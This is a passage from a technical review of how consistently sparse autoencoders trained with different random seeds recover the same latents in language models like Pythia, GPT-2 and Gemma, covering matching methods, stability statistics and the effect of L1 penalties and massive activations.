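Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of the same MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random initial weights.

The comparison used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a 131,000-latent dictionary on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

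Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, much as Huben had found when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, but many of the unmatched latents here were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Any single dictionary is therefore probably missing many interpretable latents.

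Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as they added latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU autoencoders with fewer latents. The early reproductions mostly used that kind too, so the 30% and 42% figures probably understate their overlap.

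### Whether training choices can fix it

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that low consistency is not inevitable and that researchers should measure consistency routinely. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-160M's residual stream and averaged the cosine similarity of matched decoder directions, which was 0.80 for TopK. This figure is an average similarity, not the proportion of latents shared; 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. The researchers picked the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 shows what is achievable with tuning.

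Their breakdown by frequency is more useful for finding a particular latent again. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, while the most frequent had 0.96. A language model also rated how similar in meaning the written explanations of matched latents were, giving the most similar pairs 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar 1.7.

Song and colleagues also used artificial data to show that dictionaries can differ between runs without being wrong. Dictionaries with twice as many latents as true features matched those features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two such dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same feature.

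*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. It called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table gives its results for several designs, all with 16,384 latents.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
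| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

These results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that the L1 penalty helps, whereas Song and colleagues ranked TopK highest. The disagreement may come from the averaging, since Song and colleagues counted every latent, and their ReLU dictionaries contained many that rarely fired and matched poorly. ReLU autoencoders were more stable but explained less of the variance at a similar L0.

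Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Individual ones rarely reappeared in other runs, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space every time, so they weren't just noise.

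Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but a typical latent for one of the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of the runs. Every run found the plane but divided it differently. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

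Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2-2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the larger run's, but only 2% of latents met a strict test for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The Pythia group trained on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors, so its good average results provide little evidence about whether its individual latents would recur.

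Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on Pythia-70M a smaller share of latents recurred across runs when more were active at a time. With 64 active, 64% of latents recurred in all three runs, and with 128 active, 56% did. With 256 active, only 3% did, partly because most latents in those dictionaries rarely or never fired.

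### The most important latents

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the TopK latents that mattered most to a model's predictions were less likely to recur across runs than random ones. They ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

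The cause is a few extremely large activations, which put 97% of the variance in that layer of GPT-2 along a single direction. Take that direction to be $(1, 0)$ and suppose its strength is 10. One latent pointing the same way can represent it with an activation of 10. Two latents at an angle can do it just as well:

$$8.33 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 8.33 \times (0.6,\ -0.8) = (10,\ 0)$$

TopK does not favor either solution when it has a spare slot, and infinitely many other pairs would also work, so each run learns different latents. These latents look important because removing one of the pair leaves $(5, \pm 6.67)$, which is wrong in both coordinates. An L1 penalty favors the first solution because its activations add up to 10, compared with 16.7 for the second.

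Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. The share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In ordinary ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, all of the top-50 latents recurred. The L1 penalty, which researchers had replaced because it shrinks activations, seems to have been keeping the most influential latents reproducible.

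This is consistent with the finding that unstable latents matter little, because more important latents were slightly more likely to recur across the dictionary as a whole. The trend reversed only among the most important latents, but those are the ones researchers examine when they trace which latents produce a behaviour.

### Finding the same latent again

A reproduction can confirm a general pattern without recovering any particular latent. Readable latents and feature splitting appeared in dictionaries with different seeds, sizes and training methods. A specific latent's chance of reappearing in another run depends on how often it fires and on the dictionary's width and training method. For the TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with 64 active latents, that chance averaged about 75%.

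Some latents recur far more reliably than that. Bricken and colleagues found a base64 latent so consistently that they used its presence to check whether a run had worked. Someone repeating their experiment should expect latents for base64 and Arabic script, but not necessarily the same number of them or the same division of inputs among them. Failing to find a rarer latent, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, would not show that the original was an error or that the model lacks the feature.

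Recurrence across seeds doesn't prove that a latent means something, either. The encoder direction shared by Nanda's nearly dead latents reappeared with a second seed, but it was probably a by-product of training. Still, recurrence is a useful complement to interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many latents still had convincing explanations, but the share that was stable across seeds fell sharply.

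Checking recurrence normally requires training several dictionaries, but Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to rank a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. To their surprise, latents with closer neighbours were more stable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present their latents as one valid decomposition among several.

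Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour.
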